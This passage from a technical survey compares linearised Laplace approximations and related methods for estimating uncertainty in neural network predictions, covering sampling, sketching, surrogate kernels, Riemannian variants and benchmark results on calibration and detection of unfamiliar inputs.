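The improvement on single ImageNet predictions is 0.012 with the automatically chosen $\alpha$, about as small as the 0.014 with Nyström features. The starting networks differed, so this does not settle which method is better, but most of the ensemble's advantage remains with either one.

Sampling made a larger practical difference in X-ray tomography, the reconstruction of an image from measurements taken at many angles. A network with about 3 million weights reconstructed a 251,000-pixel slice of a walnut from 7,680 measurements. With so few measurements the kernel form is the smaller problem, and each sample follows from

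$$\zeta=z_0+\tfrac1\alpha J_X^\top\big(\Lambda^{-1}+\tfrac1\alpha J_XJ_X^\top\big)^{-1}(\varepsilon-J_Xz_0),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stacks the noise vectors. This is known as Matheron's rule. An earlier linearised method took 1,260 minutes to set the prior and 196 minutes to predict, whereas sampling took 12 and 14 minutes. The average log likelihood per pixel also rose from 2.21 to 2.34, possibly because the earlier method could afford only one update of the prior. Doubling the number of measurements was out of reach for the earlier method, but raised the time for setting the prior with samples only to 15 minutes.

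### Sketching the directions that the data determine

For detecting unfamiliar inputs, a ranking may be enough, and full error bars are unnecessary. Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, rank inputs by how much of their gradient lies outside the directions that the training data determine. If the columns of $U$ are the $r$ directions with the highest curvature in the GGN, the score is

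$$\lVert J(x)\rVert_F^2-\lVert J(x)U\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score ignores the eigenvalues. If $U$ contains every direction with non-zero curvature, it is the total linearised variance, divided by the prior variance, in the limit where the data determine those directions perfectly.

The score is zero everywhere for the two-weight network, because every gradient points along the direction that the data determine. The score works as intended for the network $c\operatorname{ReLU}(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$ from the previous section, which was trained only on inputs with $x_2=0$. Its score is 0 at $(1,0)$ and $25c^2$ at $(1,5)$.

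The Lanczos algorithm can find $U$, but storing it takes $rP$ numbers. Miani and colleagues compress each direction to $s$ numbers with a random matrix that nearly preserves lengths and angles, a technique called sketching. Accumulated rounding errors make the Lanczos directions lose orthogonality, so they must be orthogonalised again. Doing that at full size would require storing them all, so the method sketches each direction as soon as it is computed and orthogonalises the sketches at the end. Miani and colleagues proved that sketching before orthogonalising causes only a small error in the score if $s$ is large enough. The required $s$ grows with the number of directions and outputs but only logarithmically with the number of weights.

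Three copies of a network with 200,000 weights take up 600,000 numbers. The same memory can hold three full directions, or 39 directions sketched to 10,000 numbers each plus the random matrix used to sketch them. Every method in the next table had a memory budget of three copies of the network. The table gives AUROC, and its last row is an average over eight classes left out of training.

| Weights | Familiar and unfamiliar images | Sketched score | Linearised, low rank | Linearised, diagonal | Ensemble |
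|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | digits, clothes | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 40,000 | clothes, digits | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 200,000 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| 4 million | faces, food | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 200 million | ImageNet, held-out classes | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | – |

Sketching has an advantage only in the larger networks. In the smallest one, the sketched score ranked pictures of clothes as more familiar than the digits the network was trained on, while a diagonal matrix worked well. The comparison also omits the trained network's own confidence, which detected house numbers with an AUROC of about 0.8 in other CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. The sketched score is therefore the best of several methods that use very little memory, but it may not be better than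 the network's confidence, which needs no extra memory. The sketch also cannot produce posterior samples.

### Training a second network to imitate the kernel

One can train another network to output the features instead of computing them from gradients. *NeuralEF* (2022) did this for the tangent kernel of an image classifier. The full kernel matrix would have had 500,000 rows, but training took half a day. *Scalable Linearized Laplace Approximation via Surrogate Neural Kernel* (Ortega, Rodríguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) trains a surrogate network $g_\phi$ with $m$ features per class so that $g_\phi(x)g_\phi(x')^\top$ matches $J(x)J(x')^\top$.

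The training targets don't require Jacobians. Let $v$ be a random vector whose entries are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Its average outer product $vv^\top$ is the identity matrix, so

$$\mathbb E\big[(J(x)v)(J(x')v)^\top\big]=J(x)J(x')^\top .$$

Each product $J(x)v$ contains only $C$ numbers and takes about as long to compute as a forward pass. Training the surrogate minimises the squared difference between its kernel and these noisy products. Squared error is smallest at the average, which here is the tangent kernel, so with enough random vectors the surrogate's kernel moves towards it.

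The surrogate must also be accurate away from the training data, so Ortega and colleagues train it on additional "context" images from another source. They also tried a deliberately wrong kernel that sets the covariance between training and context images to zero. This raises uncertainty because, in the exact predictive formula, nothing is subtracted from the prior variance at $x$ when $k(x,X)=0$.

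They tested the method on a convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST, with handwritten digits as context and Japanese characters as the unfamiliar images. The table gives AUROC for two scores: the entropy of the class probabilities and the entropy of the Gaussian over logits, which depends only on the Gaussian's covariance.

| Method | NLL | ECE | AUROC, class probabilities | AUROC, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
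| Trained network | 0.254 | 0.010 | 0.773 | – |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 0.271 | 0.023 | 0.841 | 0.992 |
| Sparse variational form | 0.252 | 0.005 | 0.677 | 0.939 |
| Surrogate | 0.253 | 0.008 | 0.789 | 0.784 |
| Surrogate, biased kernel | 0.253 | 0.008 | 0.821 | 0.982 |

Biasing the kernel raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 0.982 without worsening the NLL or ECE. But the digits and Japanese characters are both white handwriting on a black background, so the context images closely resembled the test images. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that the gain depends on choosing representative context data, which is hard when the unfamiliar inputs are unknown. The sparse variational form approximates the same tangent kernel and reached 0.939 without the bias, so the surrogate's 0.784 may be due more to how poorly it approximates the kernel than to the kernel itself. Even with the bias, the surrogate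 did not beat the last-layer approximation at detection, though it gave better predictions on familiar images.

### Uncertainty in a single forward pass

After the posterior is fitted, each prediction still requires computing the Jacobian at the new input. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (2026) identifies Jacobians and large linear systems as the main computational burden of using the tangent kernel directly. Backpropagation computes the gradient of one output at a time, so a classifier with 1,000 classes requires 1,000 backward passes per image. For a ResNet-50, this Jacobian has 25 billion entries and takes up 100 gigabytes.

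Sampling and Nyström features avoid most of this work. Forward-mode differentiation carries a direction $v$ through the network alongside the input and returns $J(x)v$ for all outputs at once. To predict on ImageNet, Antorán and colleagues needed 90 such passes for their samples, and Deng and colleagues needed 20 for their directions. The sparse variational form and the sketched score still involve a gradient for every output.

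Li, Klasson and colleagues (2025), in *Streamlining Prediction in Bayesian Deep Learning*, reduce the work to a single pass by linearising each layer separately. They start with a Gaussian over the weights, from a Laplace approximation or another method, and pass a mean and covariance from layer to layer. At a linear layer $h=Wa+b$, they assume that the incoming activations $a$ are independent of the layer's weights. The mean is

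$$\mathbb E[h]=\mathbb E[W]\,\mathbb E[a]+\mathbb E[b].$$

If the weights are also independent of one another, the variance of each unit is

$$\operatorname{Var}[h_k]=\operatorname{Var}[b_k]+\sum_i\mathbb E[a_i]^2\operatorname{Var}[W_{ki}]+\sum_{i,j}\mathbb E[W_{ki}]\mathbb E[W_{kj}]\operatorname{Cov}[a_i,a_j]+\sum_i\operatorname{Var}[a_i]\operatorname{Var}[W_{ki}].$$

The method treats $h$ as Gaussian, although products of Gaussian variables are not Gaussian. It then replaces the nonlinearity $g$ with its tangent at the mean, so a unit's output has mean $g(\mathbb E[h_k])$ and variance $g'(\mathbb E[h_k])^2\operatorname{Var}[h_k]$.

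The two-weight network shows how the layer-by-layer method differs from linearising the whole network at once. With a diagonal posterior, each weight has variance $1/6$. Linearising the whole network gives the slope a variance of $1/6+1/6\approx0.33$, while the layer-by-layer method adds the product of the variances and gives $0.36$. With the full posterior, each weight has variance $6/11$ and the two weights have covariance $-5/11$. The layer-by-layer method ignores this covariance because the weights are in different layers, so it gives a slope variance of $1.39$, compared with $0.18$ for the linearised model. Li and colleagues rescale the predictive variance by a constant chosen on validation data, which can correct its overall level but not its relative size at different inputs.

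Attention layers in a transformer are harder because they multiply two matrices of activations, the queries and keys, apply a softmax, and use the result to average a third matrix, the values. The method fixes the queries and keys at their means and treats only the values as uncertain, so the output is linear in the values. It also assumes that the two branches of each residual connection are independent, which Li and colleagues think could be harmful.

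They fine-tuned a vision transformer on five image data sets and fitted a diagonal Laplace approximation to the attention layers of its last two blocks. The table gives negative log-likelihood (NLL), then expected calibration error (ECE). Sampling used 50 draws of the weights.

| Images | Sampled networks | Linearised network | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.170 / 0.006 | 0.092 / 0.011 | 0.086 / 0.009 |
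| CIFAR-100 | 0.444 / 0.022 | 0.459 / 0.024 | 0.456 / 0.027 |
| Textures | 1.238 / 0.197 | 1.197 / 0.155 | 1.068 / 0.042 |
| Satellite images | 0.461 / 0.129 | 0.385 / 0.053 | 0.353 / 0.017 |
| ImageNet-R, 100 classes | 1.208 / 0.070 | 1.180 / 0.057 | 1.264 / 0.130 |

The faster method matched or beat the fully linearised network on every data set except ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The method's extra scaling constant may explain part of its advantage on textures and satellite images.

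Results were much weaker with GPT-2, where the approximation covered the fully connected layers in the last four blocks. Each task has two possible answers. The table gives accuracy in percent, then NLL.

| Task | Sampled networks | Linearised network | Layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 38.3 / 0.814 | 69.8 / 0.650 | 64.1 / 0.684 |
| WiC, word meaning in context | 50.0 / 0.858 | 61.1 / 0.730 | 50.0 / 0.719 |
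| MRPC, paraphrases | 33.5 / 1.219 | 71.0 / 0.660 | 66.5 / 0.629 |

On WiC, none of the methods beat the NLL of 0.693 that comes from giving each answer 50% probability. On MRPC, the accuracies of sampling and the layer-by-layer method add up to exactly 100%, as they would if one method always gave one answer and the other always gave the opposite. Always giving 66.5% probability to the more common answer would produce an NLL of 0.638, nearly as good as the layer-by-layer result. The linearised network was clearly more accurate on all three tasks, so for this model the single forward pass lost information that the full Jacobian kept.

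## Where the linear and Gaussian assumptions fail, and proposed corrections

The linearised Laplace approximation describes the weights with one Gaussian around one trained network, leaves out the network's second derivatives, and starts from a prior on individual weights. These choices can cause errors that faster computation can't correct. Researchers have proposed a correction for each, but these usually require extra computation or retraining.

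### Equivalent weights

In the two-weight network $f(x)=c\,a\,x$ from earlier sections, the weights that produce the trained function lie on a curve, but the Gaussian spreads along a straight line.

Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, trace the underfitting of sampled networks to this mismatch. They split a sample from the posterior into

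$$\theta=\theta_*+u+v,$$

where $u$ lies in the directions with curvature in the GGN and $v$ in the directions with none. In regression $J(x_n)v=0$ for every training input, so the linearised network's output there depends only on $u$. The original network's output does change with $v$, and $v$ has the full prior variance of $1/\alpha$.

To test this explanation, Roy and colleagues computed the GGN of a small digit classifier from more and more training images, which leaves fewer flat directions. The sampled networks underfitted less as the number of images rose. This fits the explanation, but extra images also narrow the posterior in the other directions, which could also reduce underfitting.

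The argument depends on the covariance and the Jacobian having the same flat directions. With a diagonal matrix, these directions no longer match, which may be why linearised prediction did so badly on the CIFAR-10 network described earlier. Even with the full GGN, linearisation removes the problem only for infinitesimal changes. The covariance still depends on which of many equivalent weight settings training happened to reach, as it did for Pal and Rai's rescaled ReLU units.

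Roy and colleagues extend the property to the original network with a sampler they call Laplace diffusion. It replaces one large random step with many small ones and recomputes the curvature after each:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\sqrt h\;U(\theta)\,\big(\Lambda(\theta)+\alpha I\big)^{-1/2}\varepsilon .$$

Here $h$ is the step size, $\varepsilon$ is a vector of standard normal numbers, and the columns of $U(\theta)$ are the highest-curvature directions of the GGN at the current weights, with eigenvalues $\Lambda(\theta)$. The path can then bend with the network's geometry. In the two-weight network, many small steps whose sizes add up to 1 give a mean slope of about 1.05 and a standard deviation of about 0.4. Ordinary sampling gives 0.55 and 0.83, while the true posterior has a mean of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.47.

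The diffusion never moves along flat directions, which can remove uncertainty that matters. In the earlier example $c\operatorname{ReLU}(a_1x_1+a_2x_2)$, trained only with $x_2=0$, it leaves $a_2$ at its trained value and gives the unfamiliar input $(1,5)$ no more variance than $(1,0)$. Roy and colleagues also define a second diffusion that moves only among weights with identical training predictions, which would vary $a_2$. They alternate between the two in a toy regression problem but use only the first in the image experiments.

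The table gives accuracy in percent, then NLL. The networks had 44,000 weights for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 270,000 for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 98.8 / 0.042 | 90.4 / 0.279 | 91.3 / 0.333 |
| Sampled networks | 15.7 / 3.669 | 9.8 / 4.507 | 71.7 / 0.997 |
| Linearised network | 93.0 / 0.295 | 86.2 / 0.423 | 86.3 / 0.614 |
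| Last-layer Laplace | 98.7 / 0.047 | 90.1 / 0.280 | 89.9 / 0.343 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.6 / 0.040 | 90.6 / 0.275 | 88.9 / 0.403 |

The diffusion corrected the underfitting of sampled networks and clearly beat the linearised network. But the linearised network was unusually weak here, losing about six points of accuracy on MNIST, whereas other experiments found almost no loss. All three methods used a prior precision tuned for the sampled networks, so the comparison probably exaggerates the diffusion's benefit over a well-tuned linearised model. On CIFAR-10 the trained network had better accuracy and NLL than the diffusion and was slightly better at detecting house numbers (AUROC 0.878 against 0.862).

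Each step of each sample needs its own run of the Lanczos algorithm, with 2,000 iterations for the smaller network and 5,000 for the larger. Diagonal or block-diagonal curvature matrices would speed this up, but Roy and colleagues avoided them because they destroy the invariance that motivates the method.

### The curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix drops

The GGN omits the product of each residual with the network's second derivatives. Jiménez, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Linearized Laplace Approximation via Quadratic Approximations*, argue that this takes the posterior away from the true Laplace approximation. Their Quadratic Laplace Approximation restores part of the missing term. For a regression network with one output, the curvature of the loss on example $n$ is

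$$A_n=J_n^\top\Lambda_nJ_n+r_n\nabla^2_\theta f(x_n;\theta_*).$$

The method keeps only the strongest direction of each $A_n$. It finds this direction by power iteration, starting with the Jacobian and repeatedly multiplying by $A_n$ and rescaling to unit length. Ten rounds were enough in the experiments. Automatic differentiation computes the Hessian-vector products without forming the full Hessian. Each training example then contributes a rank-one matrix to the posterior precision, as in the GGN for a single output, but with a corrected direction in place of the Jacobian.

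In the two-weight network, the strongest direction for both training points is $(1,1)$. The data curvature along this direction is 10 under the GGN and 9 under the rank-one correction. This lower curvature raises the standard deviation of the linearised slope from 0.43 to 0.45, closer to the true posterior's 0.47. The full Hessian also has a data curvature of 1 along $(1,-1)$, which the rank-one correction discards.

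Jiménez and colleagues predict with the linear network rather than using the quadratic network for this step too, because the quadratic network's mean prediction would differ from the trained network's output, as it does for sampled networks. They also expected the quadratic network's variance to be too large, as it is with ordinary sampling.

This choice conflicts with *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, which argues that the GGN should be used with linear prediction because both describe the same model. The conflict is strongest in regression with Gaussian noise, where the GGN posterior is exact for the linear model, so changing its precision makes it inexact. The quadratic version can be defended only as a better approximation to the original network's posterior, as in the two-weight example.

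The measured difference is too small to settle the question. Jiménez and colleagues used gap splits like those of Foong and colleagues. On the Energy data, the NLL fell from 2.870 to 2.839, with a standard error of about 0.45 for each figure. On the other four data sets, it fell by between 0.0001 and 0.0011. The restored term is proportional to the residuals, so it may be small in a network that fits its training data well.

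### Following curved regions of low loss

A more direct way to correct the Gaussian's shape is to bend its samples. Bergamin, Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace approximations for Bayesian neural networks*, treat the training loss as the height of a landscape over the weight space. They measure distance along the surface, so a small step $v$ has squared length

$$\lVert v\rVert^2+\big(\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)^\top v\big)^2 .$$

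A step is longer if it climbs or descends steeply. To draw a sample, they draw a vector from the ordinary Laplace Gaussian and use it as the starting velocity of a geodesic, the straightest possible path on the surface. The path $\theta(t)$ runs from $t=0$ to $t=1$ and satisfies

$$\ddot\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L\;\frac{\dot\theta^\top(\nabla^2\mathcal L)\,\dot\theta}{1+\lVert\nabla\mathcal L\rVert^2}.$$

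When the path curves upwards, the acceleration points downhill. In the two-weight network, the earlier straight step along $(1,-1)$ halved the slope to 0.50. The geodesic with the same starting velocity ends near weights of 1.60 and 0.54, where the slope is 0.87, so the original network can make the prediction without linearisation.

Bergamin and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units on six UCI classification problems. The table gives the negative log-likelihood (NLL), with the prior precision chosen by maximising the evidence.

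| Data set | Trained | Sampled | Linearised | Riemannian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.975 | 1.209 | 0.875 | 0.454 |
| Glass | 2.084 | 1.737 | 1.365 | 1.047 |
| Ionosphere | 1.032 | 0.673 | 0.497 | 0.344 |
| Waveform | 1.076 | 0.888 | 0.640 | 0.459 |
| Australian credit | 1.306 | 0.684 | 0.570 | 0.541 |
| Breast cancer | 0.225 | 0.594 | 0.327 | 0.176 |

The Riemannian samples performed best on all six data sets, but the trained networks were poor. The linearised networks in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* had a lower NLL on all six. Those linearised networks had two hidden layers and started from much better trained networks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that part of the Riemannian samples' gain comes from repairing an overfitted network.

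The Riemannian method can also change the predicted class, whereas linearisation leaves the mean logits unchanged. On MNIST, with only 5,000 training images, accuracy rose from 95.0% to 96.7% and the NLL fell from 0.167 to 0.115, compared with 0.204 for the linearised network. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy rose from 79.9% to 83.3%. The Riemannian method also depended less on the prior. On an artificial problem with two banana-shaped classes, not optimising the prior raised the linearised network's NLL from 0.325 to 0.403, while the Riemannian method's stayed at about 0.286.

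Drawing each sample requires solving a differential equation with as many dimensions as the network has weights. Each step of the solver needs a gradient and a Hessian-vector product over the training data. Bergamin and colleagues reduced the work by using 1,000 random images per sample, but the NLL on MNIST then rose to 0.170, no better than the trained network's.

David avoids solving an equation for every sample by mapping one low-loss path in advance. The Tubular Riemannian Laplace approximation builds this path, its "spine", from the trained weights:

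1. Take a small step in the direction of lowest curvature.
2. Correct any rise in the loss with a gradient step at right angles to that direction.
3. Carry along a set of 20 or 30 high-curvature directions, and compute the posterior covariance within them at the new point.
4. Repeat, for 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on CIFAR-100.

A sample is a random point on the spine plus Gaussian noise in the high-curvature directions, and the original network makes the prediction. For networks with batch normalisation, each sample also requires a pass over some training images to recompute the layer statistics.

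The table compares the results for a ResNet-18. Each entry gives NLL, ECE and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.211 / 0.030 / 0.909 | 1.036 / 0.095 / 0.803 |
| Linearised, last layer | 0.194 / 0.022 / 0.912 | 1.479 / 0.364 / 0.874 |
| Tubular | 0.184 / 0.006 / 0.936 | 0.953 / 0.017 / 0.826 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.153 / 0.007 / 0.950 | 0.792 / 0.016 / 0.884 |

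The tubular version was as well calibrated as the ensemble but less accurate. On CIFAR-100, it had a much lower NLL than last-layer Laplace, though last-layer Laplace was better at detecting unfamiliar images. Last-layer Laplace was at a disadvantage on calibration because its prior was set using the evidence, while the tubular method's width factor was tuned for validation NLL. On CIFAR-100 that factor was 4, the largest of the three values in the reported sweep, and the NLL was still falling. The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of the calibration comes from the geometry rather than the tuning.

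David compared the tube method with full-network linearised Laplace on two toy problems. The tube method had the lower negative log-likelihood on both, with 0.03 against 0.95 for a noisy sine wave and 0.09 against 0.39 for two crescent-shaped classes. The linearised Laplace error bars on the sine wave were far too wide. But the tuned width factor for the tube was only 0.005, so almost all the variation came from moving along the spine.

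One spine also covers very little of a large network's flat region. David argues that other flat directions make the tube wider, but the algorithm samples only the high-curvature directions across it, so nearly all of a ResNet-18's millions of flat directions get no variance. The method also needs far more storage than an ensemble. Keeping 40 spine points with 30 directions each for 11 million weights takes about 55 gigabytes at four bytes per number, whereas an ensemble of five networks takes about 0.2 gigabytes. But the method needs only one training run.

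### More than one trained network

A curved distribution around one network still misses solutions that training could have reached from another starting point. MacKay had already suggested approximating the posterior by a sum of Gaussians. Eschenhagen, Daxberger and colleagues (2021), in *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, do this with an ensemble. They train $K$ networks from different random starting weights, fit a last-layer Laplace approximation to each, and average the class probabilities:

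$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k(y\mid x,\mathcal D).$$

Each $p_k$ uses the extended probit approximation. Bayes' rule would weight the networks by their evidence, but the evidence barely differed between them, so equal weights were adequate.

The networks can make different predictions for an unfamiliar input, which reveals uncertainty that no single Gaussian captures. Each Gaussian also lowers confidence where its own network's last layer is uncertain. The next table shows both effects for five networks trained on CIFAR-10. Each entry gives average confidence in percent, then AUROC. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

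| Method | House numbers | LSUN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 77.5 / 0.917 | 71.7 / 0.943 | 79.2 / 0.900 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 60.5 / 0.936 | 54.5 / 0.954 | 64.8 / 0.908 |
| Ensemble | 62.8 / 0.954 | 59.2 / 0.960 | 70.7 / 0.913 |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 52.3 / 0.962 | 48.3 / 0.969 | 61.2 / 0.920 |

The mixture had the highest AUROC in every case, but its lead over the plain ensemble was only 0.007–0.009. The ensemble alone therefore gave most of the improvement over the trained network. The drop in confidence was larger, partly because Eschenhagen and colleagues chose the smallest prior precision that kept validation confidence and accuracy-related scores within set limits.

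Adding the Gaussians to an existing ensemble takes little extra computation or memory. For a Wide-ResNet, fitting all five took 156 seconds, prediction time on the CIFAR-10 test set rose from 3.8 to 4.0 seconds, and memory rose from 55 to 58 megabytes. Most of the computation goes into training the five networks. Eschenhagen and colleagues also tried the method on a single network containing several subnetworks and got competitive results on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

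### A prior on functions

All these methods still put a Gaussian prior on the weights. Its variance is easy to set, but it is hard to tell what the prior implies about the function, such as how smooth it should be. *FSP-Laplace* (Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues, 2024) replaces this prior with a Gaussian process prior, whose mean $\mu$ and kernel $K$ describe the function directly. For example, a user can choose a kernel for smooth or periodic functions.

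Weight decay then gives way to a penalty on the function. Its exact form has no convenient formula, so the method evaluates it at a set of "context" inputs $C$, which need no labels:

$$\frac12\big(f(C;\theta)-\mu(C)\big)^\top K(C,C)^{-1}\big(f(C;\theta)-\mu(C)\big).$$

The penalty is large when the outputs at these inputs are improbable under the prior. For example, if the prior mean is zero and the outputs at two nearby context inputs have prior variance 1 and correlation 0.9, outputs of 1 and 1 give a penalty of 0.53, while outputs of 1 and −1 give 10. The kernel thus discourages rapid changes in the outputs even where there are no training data.

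A penalty on the function does not always define a probability distribution over the weights, so the Laplace approximation needs a further step. In the two-weight network, the penalty depends only on the product $ac$. The density is therefore the same at every point on the infinitely long curve $ac=1$, and its integral over the weights is infinite. Cinquin and colleagues address this by linearising the network after training. The penalty then becomes quadratic in the weights, which gives a Gaussian prior on the directions that change the function. Linearisation is useful for prediction, but here it is also necessary to make the posterior well defined.

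The ordinary linearised model has prior variance $J(x)J(x)^\top/\alpha$ at input $x$, which depends on the network's derivatives and can vary greatly between inputs. Away from the data, a function-space prior with mean $\mu$ and kernel $K$ instead pulls the trained function towards $\mu$ and the error bars towards the spread that $K$ specifies. With a periodic kernel, for example, the model can continue a repeating pattern beyond the observations.

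The network's derivatives still limit the shape of the error bars, because the linearised model can change the output only by linear combinations of those derivatives. For $f(x)=c\,a\,x$, every such combination is a multiple of $x$, so the standard deviation grows in proportion to $|x|$ whatever kernel we choose. The context inputs must also cover the region where the prior should apply.

Cinquin and colleagues report better results on tasks with useful prior knowledge, such as scientific problems, and competitive results on general regression, classification and detection of unfamiliar inputs. But the new penalty changes the training objective, so the method can't add error bars to an already trained network. David points out that pulling the function towards a prior mean can also reduce the network's accuracy, whereas a method applied after training leaves the network unchanged.

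## Measured calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, against other methods

Ensembles, temperature scaling and conformal prediction also quantify the uncertainty in a network's predictions, but they do not need a curvature matrix. *Laplace Redux*, by Daxberger and colleagues, was the reference comparison of its time. It first compared versions of the Laplace approximation with one another and then tested two of them against other methods.

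### The default recipe

The versions differed in which weights were uncertain, what form the curvature matrix took, how the prior precision was set and how logits were converted into probabilities. Daxberger and colleagues tried most combinations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. For an already trained network, they recommend a Gaussian over the last layer only, with KFAC applied to the GGN, a prior precision that maximises the evidence, and the extended probit approximation.

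Restricting the approximation to the last layer usually worked better than covering all the weights, because it underfitted less. KFAC clearly beat a diagonal matrix. It did not clearly do so in the experiments of Lee and colleagues, who also tuned the number of data points. The GGN tended to do better on familiar data and the empirical Fisher on unfamiliar data. The Laplace bridge was as fast as the probit approximation but usually less accurate.

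When good training settings are unknown, they suggest instead optimising the prior precision during training, with KFAC over all the weights. On CIFAR-10, this outperformed fitting the approximation after training when there was no data augmentation, but only matched it with augmentation and a well-tuned network.

A full matrix can still be worthwhile if the network is small enough. For a small convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.832 with a diagonal matrix, 0.836 with KFAC and 0.876 with the full GGN. Accuracy differed by at most half a percentage point, and the full matrix doubled the prediction time.

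### Lower confidence without better detection

The main comparison tested the default Laplace approximation and a "robust" version that replaced KFAC and the GGN with a full empirical Fisher matrix for the last layer. The other methods were an ensemble of five networks, variational inference, SWAG, and a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that works with small batches of data. The table gives averages over three unfamiliar data sets for each training set: letters, clothes and Japanese characters for MNIST, and house numbers, scenes and CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10. Confidence is in percent.

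| Method | MNIST, confidence | MNIST, AUROC | CIFAR-10, confidence | CIFAR-10, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 75.0 | 0.965 | 76.1 | 0.921 |
| Laplace, default | 67.5 | 0.962 | 69.0 | 0.922 |
| Laplace, robust | 56.1 | 0.964 | 55.7 | 0.924 |
| Ensemble of five | 65.7 | 0.975 | 65.4 | 0.940 |
| Variational inference | 73.2 | 0.958 | 58.8 | 0.887 |
| Monte Carlo sampling | 69.2 | 0.961 | 69.4 | 0.906 |
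| SWAG | 75.8 | 0.965 | 68.1 | 0.913 |

On CIFAR-10, the default version lowered confidence on unfamiliar images by 7 percentage points and the robust version by 20. AUROC rose by only 0.001 and 0.003, less than the reported uncertainty of about 0.005. On MNIST, AUROC fell slightly. On CIFAR-10, variational inference was less confident than the ensemble on unfamiliar images, but it was the worst method at telling them apart from familiar ones.

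Confidence can fall without any gain in detection. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, a familiar input has a logit of 4 and an unfamiliar one a logit of 3, which gives confidences of 0.982 and 0.953. If both logits have a variance of 20, the probit approximation reduces these to 0.793 and 0.733. The unfamiliar input's confidence falls by 22 percentage points, but the two inputs keep the same order. Dividing both logits by 3 would have almost the same effect. Detection improves only if the variance is larger for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones with similar logits, and the last layer's features apparently provided little information to distinguish them.

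On CIFAR-10, Daxberger and colleagues found that both Laplace versions detected unfamiliar inputs better than variational inference, Monte Carlo sampling and SWAG. They stated this as a general conclusion, but SWAG had a slightly higher AUROC on MNIST. The ensemble was best on both datasets.

On familiar test images, the default version had the lowest ECE of all the methods and kept the trained network's accuracy. The robust version was slightly worse calibrated on these images but did best on rotated digits and corrupted photographs.

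### Changes of hospital, reviewer and country

WILDS, a collection of data sets with naturally occurring shifts, is a more realistic test than rotated digits. Daxberger and colleagues used five of its tasks: finding tumours in tissue slides from new hospitals, classifying land use in satellite images from other regions and years, detecting toxic comments across demographic groups, judging product reviews by new reviewers, and estimating wealth from satellite images of other countries. They applied last-layer Laplace to networks that the creators of WILDS had already trained, including DistilBERT, a small language model. They departed from the default recipe by drawing 10,000 samples of the logits and, on four of the five tasks, using a full covariance matrix.

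Laplace was much better calibrated than the trained networks, and competitive with ensembles and temperature scaling, especially on the shifted data. Laplace and temperature scaling each had one constant, fitted by minimising the NLL on the same unshifted validation set. Temperature scaling needs no curvature matrix, so the four classification tasks give little reason to prefer Laplace. Laplace has a clearer use for the wealth estimates, a regression problem to which temperature scaling does not apply. The ensembles may have been an unusual comparison, since their members were trained by different methods and some were less accurate than others.

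The strongest argument for last-layer Laplace over the other Bayesian methods is its speed. Training and prediction took barely longer than with an ordinary network, while ensembles, variational inference and Monte Carlo sampling took two to five times as long. SWAG nearly doubled the training time, and its recommended 30 samples made prediction more than ten times slower. Laplace with sampled logits was about 20% slower than with the probit approximation.

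### Newer evaluations of pretrained models

Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey still describes ensembles as the de facto gold standard. Citing earlier work, it adds that the ensemble's advantage narrows once its members are properly calibrated, and that common scores on familiar data exaggerate it unless every method gets the same calibration step. *Laplace Redux* did not apply temperature scaling, one such step, to the ensembles or single networks in its main comparison.

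*Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which introduces a software framework for uncertainty methods, includes temperature scaling in a test of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The test uses a network pretrained on the large ImageNet-21k collection and fine-tuned three times on the usual thousand ImageNet classes. A single network classified 80.7% of the test images correctly, and the ensemble of three classified 82.2% correctly. After temperature scaling, the ensemble could classify 67.9% of the images with an error rate of 5%, leaving the rest to a person. Last-layer Laplace cannot offer a comparable gain in accuracy, because it leaves the mean logits unchanged. The benchmark does not include Laplace, so it provides no direct comparison with the ensemble on this network.

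Chun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Transformation Network*, do use Laplace as a baseline, for image classifiers and for language models that answer questions. Their own method trains a small network on top of the pretrained one. From the last hidden layer, the small network predicts a distribution over a scaling factor $A$ for the logits $z$. The result gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution,

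$$\operatorname{softplus}(Az)+b ,$$

where softplus is a smooth function with positive values and $b$ is a learned constant for each class. Temperature scaling uses the same factor for every input, whereas here $A$ depends on the input. The probit approximation also scales each input's logits differently, but it derives the factor from the weight covariance. Chun and colleagues learn it from a small labelled data set.

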